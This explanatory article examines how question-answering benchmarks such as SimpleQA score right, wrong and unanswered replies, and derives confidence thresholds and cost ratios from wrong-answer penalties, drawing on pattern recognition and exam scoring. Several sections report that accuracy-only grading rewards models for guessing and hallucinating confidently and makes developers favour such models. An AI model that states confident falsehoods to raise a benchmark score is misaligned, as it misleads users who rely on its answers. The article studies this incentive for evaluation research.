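# Choosing the wrong-answer penalty in question-answering benchmarks and the error costs it encodes

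## How question-answering benchmarks score right, wrong and missing answers

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in reply to a written request (the prompt). In a short-answer benchmark, each question has one brief answer, such as a name, a date or a number, and the model has to supply it without a list of options. Developers publish benchmark results when they release a model, and leaderboards use them to rank models. Every result depends on a scoring rule, which sets the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer.

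SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a widely used benchmark of 4,326 questions written by human trainers (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second trainer answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed. To make the set difficult, trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model replies got it wrong. After a further check by a third trainer, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

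### Three grades, and the replies that fall between them

A second language model, the grader, reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns one of three grades. A reply is *correct* if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is *incorrect* if it contradicts the reference answer, even if the contradiction is hedged. It is *not attempted* if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst and adds that van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look the match up on the internet. The general term for a reply that gives no answer is *abstention*.

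Most replies are easy to grade. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies by hand and disagreed with the grader on two. Hedged and evasive replies are harder. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google examined them in *SimpleQA Verified*, which cut the benchmark down to 1,000 cleaner questions. They ran the original grader ten times on each reply and read the replies on which its grades varied most. In one case the question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department (seven). The model replied that the series gives no exact number but that he had been there a very long time. This reply could be taken as a false claim about the series or as a polite way of not answering.

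Haas and colleagues also changed the grade for a reply that lists several candidate answers without choosing one, from incorrect to not attempted. This makes no difference if a benchmark counts only correct answers, since both grades earn nothing, but each regraded reply changes the score if the benchmark deducts points for errors.

Other researchers define abstention differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses model graders alongside a fixed word-matching rule, which counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains one of ten expressions such as "not sure" or "unable to answer". The rule needs little computation and gives the same result every time, but it would classify "I'm not sure, but I think it was Weghorst" as an abstention, while SimpleQA's instructions would make it a correct answer. Answers can also be missing for reasons other than admitted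 uncertainty. The same paper counts a reply as an abstention when a model runs out of space before it finishes reasoning. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark about the limits of what models know, separates abstention for lack of knowledge from refusals on policy grounds and from replies that the scoring software cannot read.

### What accuracy counts

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Wrong and missing answers both count as zero, even if the grader recorded them separately. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified* on many models with a grader that marks each answer as right, wrong or missing. Its page for the benchmark reports the share correct because that figure is the easiest to interpret.

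Suppose a model is asked what year a certain small town opened its public library. Its best candidate is 1911, and its *confidence*, the probability it assigns to that answer being right, is 40%. Suppose also that the 40% is accurate. Answering then earns 1 point with probability 0.4 and 0 points otherwise, an average of 0.4 points, while abstaining earns 0. Over a hundred such questions, a model that always answers gets about 40 right and 60 wrong, for an accuracy of about 40%, while a model that always abstains scores 0%. Even at 1% confidence, answering earns 0.01 points more on average than abstaining. Answering has the higher average score at any confidence above 0%, and the two choices tie at 0%.

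Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*), prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, which gives 1 for a correct reply and 0 for anything else, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. If one of a finite set of possible replies is correct, at least one of them must have a nonzero chance of being correct, so giving that reply has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always earns zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds a distinction by format. On multiple-choice tests, guessing raises the expected score even for a model that knows nothing, since a random pick among four options is right a quarter of the time. On open questions, the model needs at least a little information about the answer before guessing helps.

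The 60 wrong answers in the example are *hallucinations*, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements that a model generates with confidence. A model that wrongly answers "1911" with no sign of doubt has hallucinated, and scoring by accuracy gives no reason to prevent this.

### Why selection by accuracy favours guessers

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and between data and training methods, so the scoring rule affects how models are developed. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), describes two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A admits when it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. B scores higher on accuracy, so a developer who selects by accuracy keeps B.

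Two OpenAI models come close to this pair. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher, but its error rate is also 56 points higher, which is about twelve more errors for each additional correct answer. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does, and accuracy does not penalize errors. In a different run that OpenAI had published, the newer model answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The percentages differ between the runs, but the ranking and the gap in errors are similar.

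Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive more directly in the same paper by adding a safeguard to four leading models. Each model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With the safeguard, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from about 28% to 9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5. Accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61% and from 49% to 42% respectively, because the safeguard held back some right answers. Accuracy fell for the other two models as well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have discarded the safeguard in all four cases.

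This establishes the incentive, but it is less certain how far the incentive explains hallucinations in current models, and not all developers have followed it. Wei and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku left 75% of SimpleQA questions unanswered, while OpenAI's GPT-4o left 1%. Epoch AI found a similar spread among later models on SimpleQA Verified, where Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Some developers evidently accept a lower accuracy score in return for fewer errors, which the score does not reward. A reader who sees only accuracy cannot tell whether a low score comes from unanswered questions or a lack of knowledge.

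### Ten influential benchmarks

Developers could offset binary grading with other tests if only a few benchmarks used it. To see how common it is, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own test. The table follows the classification in the 2025 preprint.

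| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | Following written instructions | Pass or fail on each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with reference answer | None |
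| WildBench | Requests from real chatbot users | Mark from 1 to 10 by a judge model | Slight |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 difficult tasks of mixed kinds | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (Level 5) | Competition mathematics | Match with reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to real software | Code passes the tests | None |
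| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match | None |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) instructs the judge model to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" may well receive a 3 or 4. The published score subtracts 5 from each mark and doubles the result, so "I don't know" would score −4 or −2 and the flawed reply 0 or 2. This is an interpretation of the instructions, and a judge model could score "I don't know" higher in practice.

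The sample is small and reflects which benchmarks leaderboards feature. HELM's wider collection includes tests that reward uncertainty. In one test on social bias, "I don't know" is the correct answer to many questions because they leave out the information needed to answer them. Several of the ten benchmarks, most obviously SWE-bench, are also quite different from short-answer tests. The pattern nevertheless holds outside the sample. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* examines four other well-known benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) and finds that none rewards abstaining.

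### Why calibration does not replace a penalty

Humanity's Last Exam also reports a number for *calibration*, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated model states 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. Wei and colleagues measured calibration by asking models to state a confidence with each answer, and by asking a model the same question 100 times to see whether the answers it repeated most often were the most reliable. By both measures, more confident answers were right more often, but all the models overstated their confidence when asked for it.

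Reporting calibration alongside accuracy does not replace a penalty for wrong answers, because calibration error does not measure how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues give two examples. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, because its confidence matches its accuracy, yet it has hallucinated on every question. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error and has never hallucinated. The model in the library example is less extreme. If it answers all hundred questions and marks each answer "40%", its calibration is perfect, but its readers still receive 60 wrong dates, and some will copy them down without the percentage.

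Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It doesn't determine whether a 40% chance of being right is high enough to justify answering, which depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. A model needs reasonable calibration to decide well when to answer, so calibration and scores that penalize wrong answers are complementary measures.

SimpleQA's official summary score partly accounts for errors. It is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model gets right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it still encourages a model to guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. Under their formula, the threshold is actually lower, because one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score. For GPT-4o, which has an F-score of 38.4%, the threshold is about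 19%.

They suggest a *wrong-answer penalty* instead, under which a correct answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a set number of points. With a penalty of 9, a model finishes above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right, which none of the models they tested achieved. They concede that the number is "somewhat arbitrary" and tie it to the user's particular purpose. The penalty determines whether the model that is 40% sure about the library should answer. At a penalty of half a point, answering is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points on average, so the model should answer. At a penalty of 1, answering is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain, even though its knowledge is the same.

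## The ratio of costs that a penalty states

For the library question, the better choice switches from answering to abstaining somewhere between a penalty of half a point and a penalty of 1, and the average score of each choice shows where. Call the model's probability of being right p and the wrong-answer penalty L. An answer earns 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its average score is

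p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is the better choice when p − L(1 − p) > 0. Expanding the bracket gives p + pL − L > 0, and collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L. Dividing both sides by 1 + L leaves

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*, t. Answering scores better on average when confidence is above t, abstaining scores better when it is below t, and the two tie at t. Solving for L gives L = t/(1 − t), so an author who wants answers only above 80% confidence should set the penalty to 0.8/0.2 = 4. For the library question, where p is 0.4, answering and abstaining tie at a penalty of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

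| Penalty L | Threshold t | Errors per 100 answers that bring the total to zero | Average score of an answer given at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | 25 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 | −1.00 |
| 19 | 95% | 5 | −3.00 |
| 99 | 99% | 1 | −19.00 |

Researchers have used values across this range. Kalai and colleagues tested models at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived the same threshold and tested penalties up to 100.

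The threshold rises more slowly as the penalty grows. Increasing the penalty from 0 to 1 raises the threshold by 50 percentage points, while increasing it from 9 to 99 raises it by only 9. Two authors who choose penalties of 9 and 99 therefore disagree only about answers with a confidence between 90% and 99%. Their published scores could still differ widely, because at a penalty of 99 one error cancels 99 correct answers.

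The threshold also applies to a whole test. A model's total is above zero only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds t, which is why Wei and colleagues could equate a penalty of 9 with a 90% requirement. But a positive total can include answers that were expected to lower it. Suppose the penalty is 9 and a model with accurate confidence answers 60 questions at 99% confidence and 40 at 80%. On average, the first group earns 54 points and the second loses 40, for a total of 14. The model would have averaged 54 if it had left the second group blank.

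All of this assumes that p is accurate. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of success. An overconfident model can follow the rule exactly and still lose points.

### Three values behind the ratio

A missing answer has consequences even though abstaining earns 0 on this scale. The person who asked has to search elsewhere, wait for a colleague or go without. L therefore depends on these consequences as well as on the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one.

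Let R, N and W be the values to the user of a right answer, no answer and a wrong answer, all in the same unit. Answering is worth pR + (1 − p)W on average and abstaining is worth N. Answering is better when

p > (N − W)/(R − W).

This is the threshold t again, and converting it with L = t/(1 − t) gives

L = (N − W)/(R − N).

The numerator is how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the denominator is how much better a right answer is than no answer. Their quotient is the *cost ratio*. The formula applies when a right answer is better than none and a wrong answer is no better than none.

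Suppose a right answer saves the user 10 minutes, no answer loses them 2 minutes, and a wrong answer means 60 minutes of work has to be redone. Then R = 10, N = −2 and W = −60. A wrong answer is 58 minutes worse than no answer and a right answer is 12 minutes better, so L = 58/12, or about 4.8, and the threshold t is about 0.83. Setting N to 0 instead gives L = 60/10 = 6 and a threshold of about 0.86.

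The two thresholds lead to different decisions on an answer with 84% confidence. Giving it loses the user 1.2 minutes on average (0.84 × 10 − 0.16 × 60 = −1.2), but abstaining loses 2 minutes, so the user is better off with the answer. Someone who counted abstaining as losing no time would abstain.

The table keeps the values of right and wrong answers fixed and changes only what happens when the model abstains.

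| Effect of no answer on the user | L | t |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 3 minutes, because the reply names a good place to look | 9 | 90% |
| Nothing | 6 | 86% |
| Costs 2 minutes | 4.8 | 83% |
| Costs 10 minutes | 2.5 | 71% |
| Costs 60 minutes, as much as a wrong answer | 0 | 0% |

The penalty is higher when abstaining is more useful, because a wrong answer then replaces something better. In the last row, accuracy is the right score. A penalty of 0 therefore implies that a wrong answer is no worse than an abstention, not that it is harmless.

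The value of a wrong answer is an average, because errors do different amounts of damage. If half of the errors in the example waste 20 minutes and half waste 100, the average is still 60 and the penalty is still 4.8. If the model can predict from the question which kind of error it might make, a single penalty is too coarse. The milder errors need a penalty of 1.5 and a threshold of 60%, and the worse ones need a penalty of about 8.2 and a threshold of 89%.

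### Chow's reject rule and Elkan's cost matrix

Kalai et al. and Terven et al. both trace the rule to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition, the field that includes machines for reading printed characters. Such a machine can either name a character or reject it, which sends it for rescanning or to a human inspector. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely character falls below a fixed level. That level depends on the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct reading in the same way as the three-value threshold above. Chow's t is the highest chance of error that the machine should accept, or 1 minus the threshold used here, so a penalty of 4 gives a t of 0.2.

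He studied the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Rejecting a character can prevent an error, but some rejected characters would have been read correctly. At the threshold, the number of correct answers lost for each error avoided equals the penalty. With a penalty of 4, answers at the threshold have an 80% chance of being right, so withholding five of them removes four correct answers and one error on average. The score loses 4 points from the correct answers and regains 4 from the avoided penalty. Withholding more confident answers would lower the score on average.

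Chow's analysis assumes that the machine has the true probabilities. A language model has to estimate them, so its estimation errors add to the errors that the rule allows.

Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) sets the problem out more generally. Its central tool is the *cost matrix*, a table with a row for each possible decision, a column for each possible state of the world, and a cost in every cell. The best decision is the one whose row has the lowest average cost, given the probabilities of the columns. The ten-minute example looks like this, with costs in minutes and savings as negative costs:

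| Decision | The model's best answer is right | The model's best answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give the answer | −10 | 60 |
| Abstain | 2 | 2 |

At 84% confidence the top row averages 1.2 minutes and the bottom row 2 minutes, so answering is again the better choice.

Elkan warned that cost matrices are often wrong because their entries are measured from different baselines. His example was a well-known German data set on loan applicants. Its matrix assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, and 5 to lending to a defaulter. He objected that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash in both cases, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The profit the bank forgoes belongs in the cell for lending to a good customer.

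The same mistake is easy to make with abstention. The top-left cell already contains the 10 minutes the user loses when the model says "I don't know" but had the right answer. An author who feels that abstaining is worse in that case may also add them to the bottom-left cell, making it 12. Counting them twice lowers the penalty from 4.8 to about 2.6 and the threshold from 83% to about 73%, and the model would then give answers that take more of the user's time than abstaining would.

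The two entries for abstention can also legitimately differ, as long as each records time the user actually spends. For example, the questions a model gets wrong may also be harder to look up, so that when the model abstains, the user spends 15 minutes on those and 1 minute on the rest. The penalty is then (60 − 15)/(10 + 1), or about 4.1.

### The same incentives on three scales

Elkan also observed that multiplying every entry in the matrix by the same positive number, which changes the unit, or adding the same amount to every entry, which changes the baseline, does not change the best decision. The ten-minute example can therefore be converted into a benchmark score. Adding 2 to the values 10, −2 and −60 gives 12, 0 and −58, and dividing by 12 gives 1, 0 and about −4.8.

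Benchmarks use three versions of the result, which look quite different. The table shows each one for a threshold of 80%. The last column applies them to a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and leaves 20 unanswered.

| Scale | Right | Missing | Wrong | Points at t = 0.8 | Average score of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty scale | 1 | 0 | −L | 1, 0, −4 | −0.20 |
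| Credit scale | 1 | t | 0 | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.76 |
| Threshold scale | 1 − t | 0 | −t | 0.2, 0, −0.8 | −0.04 |

Multiplying the penalty scale by 1 − t gives the threshold scale, because L(1 − t) = t. Adding t to every entry of the threshold scale gives the credit scale. All three have the same confidence threshold, but the difference in expected score between answering and abstaining is 1 − t times as large on the threshold and credit scales as on the penalty scale. At a threshold of 80%, answering with 85% confidence has an expected score 0.25 points higher than abstaining on the penalty scale and 0.05 points higher on the other two.

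Kalai and colleagues use the credit scale in their prompts because they consider its incentive easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, guessing scores better on average when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. In a small check, they described the rule as a penalty instead, and the results suggested similar performance. Terven and colleagues use the threshold scale to train and test a model. With the threshold at 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85, equivalent to a penalty of about 5.7 on the penalty scale. An answer's average score on the threshold scale is p − t, which is positive when the answer is worth giving.

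The credit scale is easy to misread because its *always-abstain score*, what a system earns by answering nothing, is t rather than 0. The model in the table scores 0.76, which is lower than the 0.80 a system would earn by replying "I don't know" to everything. On the penalty and threshold scales, the model's score is negative, which makes it easier to see that the model does worse than abstaining.

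The difference in size matters when someone combines results from several penalties. On the penalty scale, an error loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 99 points at a threshold of 99%, so a plain average over both would mostly reflect the second. On the threshold scale, the same errors lose 0.5 and 0.99 points. Wang and colleagues make the equivalent correction when they measure how much a model loses through bad decisions about whether to answer. They divide each loss by 1 + L, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 − t.

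### What a penalty fixes and what it measures

Every penalty encodes a cost in the narrow sense that it determines which behaviour scores best, whatever its author intended. Even if an author picks a penalty of 9 arbitrarily, a model that seeks the highest score will abstain at 85% confidence. Some exam designers deduct a quarter of a point for wrong answers on five-option questions so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. They may have no view about the harm of errors, but their rule still has a threshold of 20%.

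The stronger claim that the resulting score measures what a system is worth in use is true under the right conditions, and the conversion is then exact. In the ten-minute example, one point on the penalty scale corresponds to 12 minutes, the difference between a right answer and none. A model that gets 70% of questions right and 10% wrong scores about 0.22 points per question at a penalty of 4.8, so it saves the user about 2.6 minutes per question compared with a system that never answers. Adding up the minutes directly gives the same result.

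The conversion fails if the benchmark's questions differ from the users' questions. SimpleQA's questions, for example, are designed to be harder than everyday requests. A model might get 30% of such a benchmark right and 30% wrong, but get 85% of its users' questions right and 5% wrong. At the same penalty, the benchmark score would imply a loss of about 14 minutes per question, while in use the model would save about 7. The penalty is correct in both calculations. The difference comes from the mix of questions, so changing L cannot correct it.

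The stakes have to match as well. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator. They add that the direction of an error can matter, since overstating the limit on a capacity sign is worse than a small mistake in a student's study material. A benchmark that gives every error the same penalty does not distinguish between these cases.

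The cost of an error also depends on what people do with the answer. Suppose the user in the ten-minute example starts checking every answer against a reliable source, which takes 3 minutes. A right answer now saves 7 minutes, and a wrong one wastes 5 minutes, 3 on the check and 2 on looking elsewhere. The penalty falls from 4.8 to 3/9, or about 0.33, and the threshold falls from 83% to 25%. Some guesses that were too risky before are now worth having, even though the model and the question are the same.

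Scoring with three grades adds a further approximation. A reader may verify the date after seeing "Probably 1911, but check" and may not after seeing a flat "1911", so the two replies have different costs if the date is wrong, yet both lose the same L points. Kalai and colleagues describe the three grades as deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle hedged wording too.

### The ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec

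Benchmark authors could look for guidance on the penalty in the documents that developers publish about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Kalai and colleagues summarize the version of 18 December 2025 as ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and they call this ranking vague. Their summary may not match the current wording, because OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes do not list a change to the ranking, but they do list changes on questions with false premises, outdated guidance for older models, a new section on capabilities and limits, and unspecified small edits.

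An order of this kind implies only that the penalty L is positive. If R is greater than N and N is greater than W, both the numerator and the denominator of the cost ratio (N − W)/(R − N) are positive, but L could still be 0.01 or 1,000. The order rules out plain accuracy, which scores wrong and missing answers the same, but it allows any threshold between 0% and 100%.

Elsewhere in its October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) discusses costs more directly, though still without numbers. It tells the assistant to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user a question. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should assume the city in New York and say so, since the user can easily correct it. If a user asks for help writing a Valentine's card for a husband, the assistant should first find out more, because a generic card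 would be of little use. Irreversible mistakes, such as sending a text message to the wrong person, call for more caution. These are three-value comparisons, with the user's time as the cost of not answering, and they imply different thresholds for different requests. The same version also ranks a good answer above a refusal and a refusal above a lie, but that ranking concerns protecting confidential information and does not bear on penalties for honest mistakes.

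The ranking in the Model Spec doesn't set a numeric penalty, and it is consistent with penalties that put different models first. On SimpleQA, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini tie at a penalty of about 0.08 (4.6/56, the gap in correct answers divided by the gap in errors), which corresponds to a threshold of about 8%. At a penalty of 0.05, o4-mini scores 16.8 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores 15.0. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini is ahead, with −4.8 points to o4-mini's −56.2.

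The same division gives a break-even penalty for the two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on four models. The safeguard raises GPT-5's score at any penalty above roughly 0.23. The break-even penalty is about 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, and the other two models fall in between. A developer would discard the safeguard for all four models at a penalty of 0.1 and keep it for all four at a penalty of 1.

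## The case for counting only correct answers

GPT-5-mini ranks above o4-mini on SimpleQA when the wrong-answer penalty is 1, although o4-mini gave more correct answers. Those who favor scoring by accuracy can object that this reversal reflects how often each model answered rather than abstained, whereas a benchmark should measure knowledge.

Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered all of them. The first model answers everything. The second withholds its 30 least certain answers, of which 5 would have been right and 25 wrong, so it gives 55 right answers and 15 wrong ones. At a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the first model scores 60 − 40 = 20 and the second scores 55 − 15 = 40. The second score is twice the first, even though the models are equally accurate when they answer everything. With no penalty, each model would get its highest score, 60,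 by answering every question.

A wrong-answer penalty ranks models that answer every question in the same order as accuracy does. If each wrong answer loses L points, a model that answers all N questions and gets R right scores R − L(N − R), or (1 + L)R − LN, which rises with R at any penalty. A penalty can therefore change the ranking only through the questions that models leave unanswered. Leaving questions unanswered also loses information, because a user can discard answers below their own confidence threshold but cannot recover an answer that the model never gave.

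### How exams came to deduct points

Long before AI benchmarks existed, designers of multiple-choice exams had to decide whether to penalize wrong answers, because a student who knows nothing can still pick some right ones by luck. The traditional penalty, *formula scoring*, subtracts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer. Robert Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, explains that its original developers assumed a student either knows the answer or picks at random among all the options.

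On a question with k options, a random pick is right with probability 1/k and wrong with probability (k − 1)/k. Its average score is zero when

1/k = L(k − 1)/k,

which gives L = 1/(k − 1). Putting this penalty into t = L/(1 + L) gives t = 1/k, so the confidence threshold is exactly the success rate of a random pick.

| Options per question | Penalty L | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
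| 3 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10% |

In one of Frary's examples, a student taking a 50-question test with five options per question gets 25 right, gets 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank. If all the errors came from blind guesses, the student guessed on about 15 questions and got 3 of them right. Subtracting 12/4 = 3 points leaves 22, the number of answers the student presumably knew.

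This derivation does not include the harm an error causes. A student who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe to combine would lose 1 point on a true-false question and a quarter of a point on a five-option question, though the belief is equally dangerous in both cases.

The deduction was not meant to discourage informed guesses. A student who can rule out one of four options on each of 15 questions and guesses among the other three gets 5 right and 10 wrong on average, for a gain of 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 points. Early instructions told students not to guess when unsure. Frary credits the psychometrician Frederick Davis with pointing out in 1967 that students who ignored this advice were likely to outscore equally able students who followed it.

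Formula scoring deducts points for wrong answers to correct for blind guessing, but this rationale does not apply to open-question benchmarks such as SimpleQA. Strashny (2002) notes in *A New Scoring Algorithm for Multiple-Choice Tests* that a short-answer test is like a multiple-choice test with infinitely many options. As the number of options k grows, the deduction of 1/(k − 1) per wrong answer falls towards zero.

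Deducting points may still help measure knowledge, because an error, unlike an omission, can reveal a false belief. Strashny rates knowledge of each question from −1 (a firm false belief) through 0 (no idea) to 1 (full knowledge). The simplest version of the model allows only these three states and treats them as equally likely beforehand. If omissions are rare, a wrong short answer then implies an average knowledge of about −0.5, which corresponds to a penalty of half a point. In a version that allows partial knowledge, this average approaches zero, because even someone who almost knows the answer will get it wrong. This case for a deduction therefore depends on assumptions about the people who make errors.

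### Why the College Board dropped the deduction

The College Board once used formula scoring for the SAT, a US college-entrance exam, and the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test high-school students in individual subjects, but later dropped it for both. The old AP rule deducted a third of a point for a wrong answer on four-option questions and a quarter on five-option questions, according to the admissions blog College Explorations (2010). AP dropped these deductions starting with the May 2011 exams, according to a College Board scoring notice (2010).

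College Board spokesperson Jennifer Topiel explained the AP change in a school newspaper article, Nicholson's *College Board changes scoring of AP exams* (2010). She said research had found both scoring methods valid, and that counting only right answers would make it easier to compare the difficulty of different versions of an exam.

The SAT followed a few years later. The College Board (2014) announced on 5 March that the redesigned exam, due in spring 2016, would no longer deduct points for wrong answers. It called the new rule a "simpler, more transparent model" and encouraged students to answer every question. Education Week (2014) described the change as an attempt to remove some of the strategy from test-taking. Officials also wanted the redesign as a whole to reduce the advantage students gain from expensive tutoring, according to the Los Angeles Times report *SAT overhaul to make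 essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014).

These reasons support simple scoring and clear instructions. They do not show that the old scores were invalid, and Topiel's statement implies that the College Board did not think they were. They also do not address the harm of wrong answers, which the deduction was never designed to reflect.

### Equal knowledge, different scores

Experiments that measure knowledge and caution separately provide stronger evidence that a penalty mixes the two. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) gave 406 people 20 history questions adapted from SAT practice tests, with four options each. Some participants lost a quarter of a point per error and others lost nothing. Even with the penalty, a blind guess gained 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06 points on average, so skipping a question never raised the expected score. Participants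 later answered the same 20 questions without the option to skip, which measured their knowledge independently of their willingness to guess.

Without a penalty, 101 of 102 participants answered every question. With the penalty, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women skipped 2.84. Men knew slightly more, with 12.71 correct answers to women's 11.94 when everyone had to answer. But after controlling for knowledge, Baldiga found that a woman was still more than twice as likely as a man to skip a given question. People who skipped questions scored lower than others with the same knowledge. Women were no less confident in their answers. The later journal version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* attributes less than half of the gap in skipping to differences in attitudes to risk.

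Some participants heard that the questions came from the SAT and received their scores on an SAT-style scale. Others simply answered history questions. The penalty was the same, but the number of skipped questions differed considerably:

| Description of the test | Skipped by men | Skipped by women |
|---|---|---|
| History questions | 2.00 | 3.68 |
| Questions from the SAT | 1.06 | 2.04 |

Evidence from real exams is mixed on how wrong-answer penalties affect the gender gap in scores. Coffman and Klinowski (*The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, 2020) found that removing the penalty from Chile's national college-entrance exam narrowed the gap among the strongest students. In an exam taken by more than 500 economics students at a Spanish university, Perrone and Funk (*Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, 2016) randomly varied which questions carried a penalty.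 Women outscored men on both kinds of question, and by more on those with a penalty. Risk-averse students answered differently but did not score lower overall.

One possible explanation is that mild caution often barely lowers the expected score, because an answer just above the confidence threshold is worth only slightly more than a blank. In Baldiga's experiment, the threshold was 20%, below the 25% success rate of a random guess, so leaving any question blank lowered the expected score.

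Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, separate a penalised score into knowledge, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones, and the tendency to answer. In one of their examples, a test-taker would get half the questions right if they answered them all, is fairly good at spotting errors, and loses 1 point for each wrong answer. Answering everything earns 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 points per question, and withholding everything also earns 0. The best policy is to withhold the least certain half, which earns 0.23. The same person can therefore score anything from 0 to 0.23 per question by being more or less cautious.

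Practice may not teach students to stop omitting too many questions. Arnold and colleagues cite an earlier classroom study in which students omitted 25% of questions on average, when omitting 10% would have been best, and did not improve over three exams. However, students in that study earned a small bonus for right answers they had withheld, which may have encouraged them to omit more.

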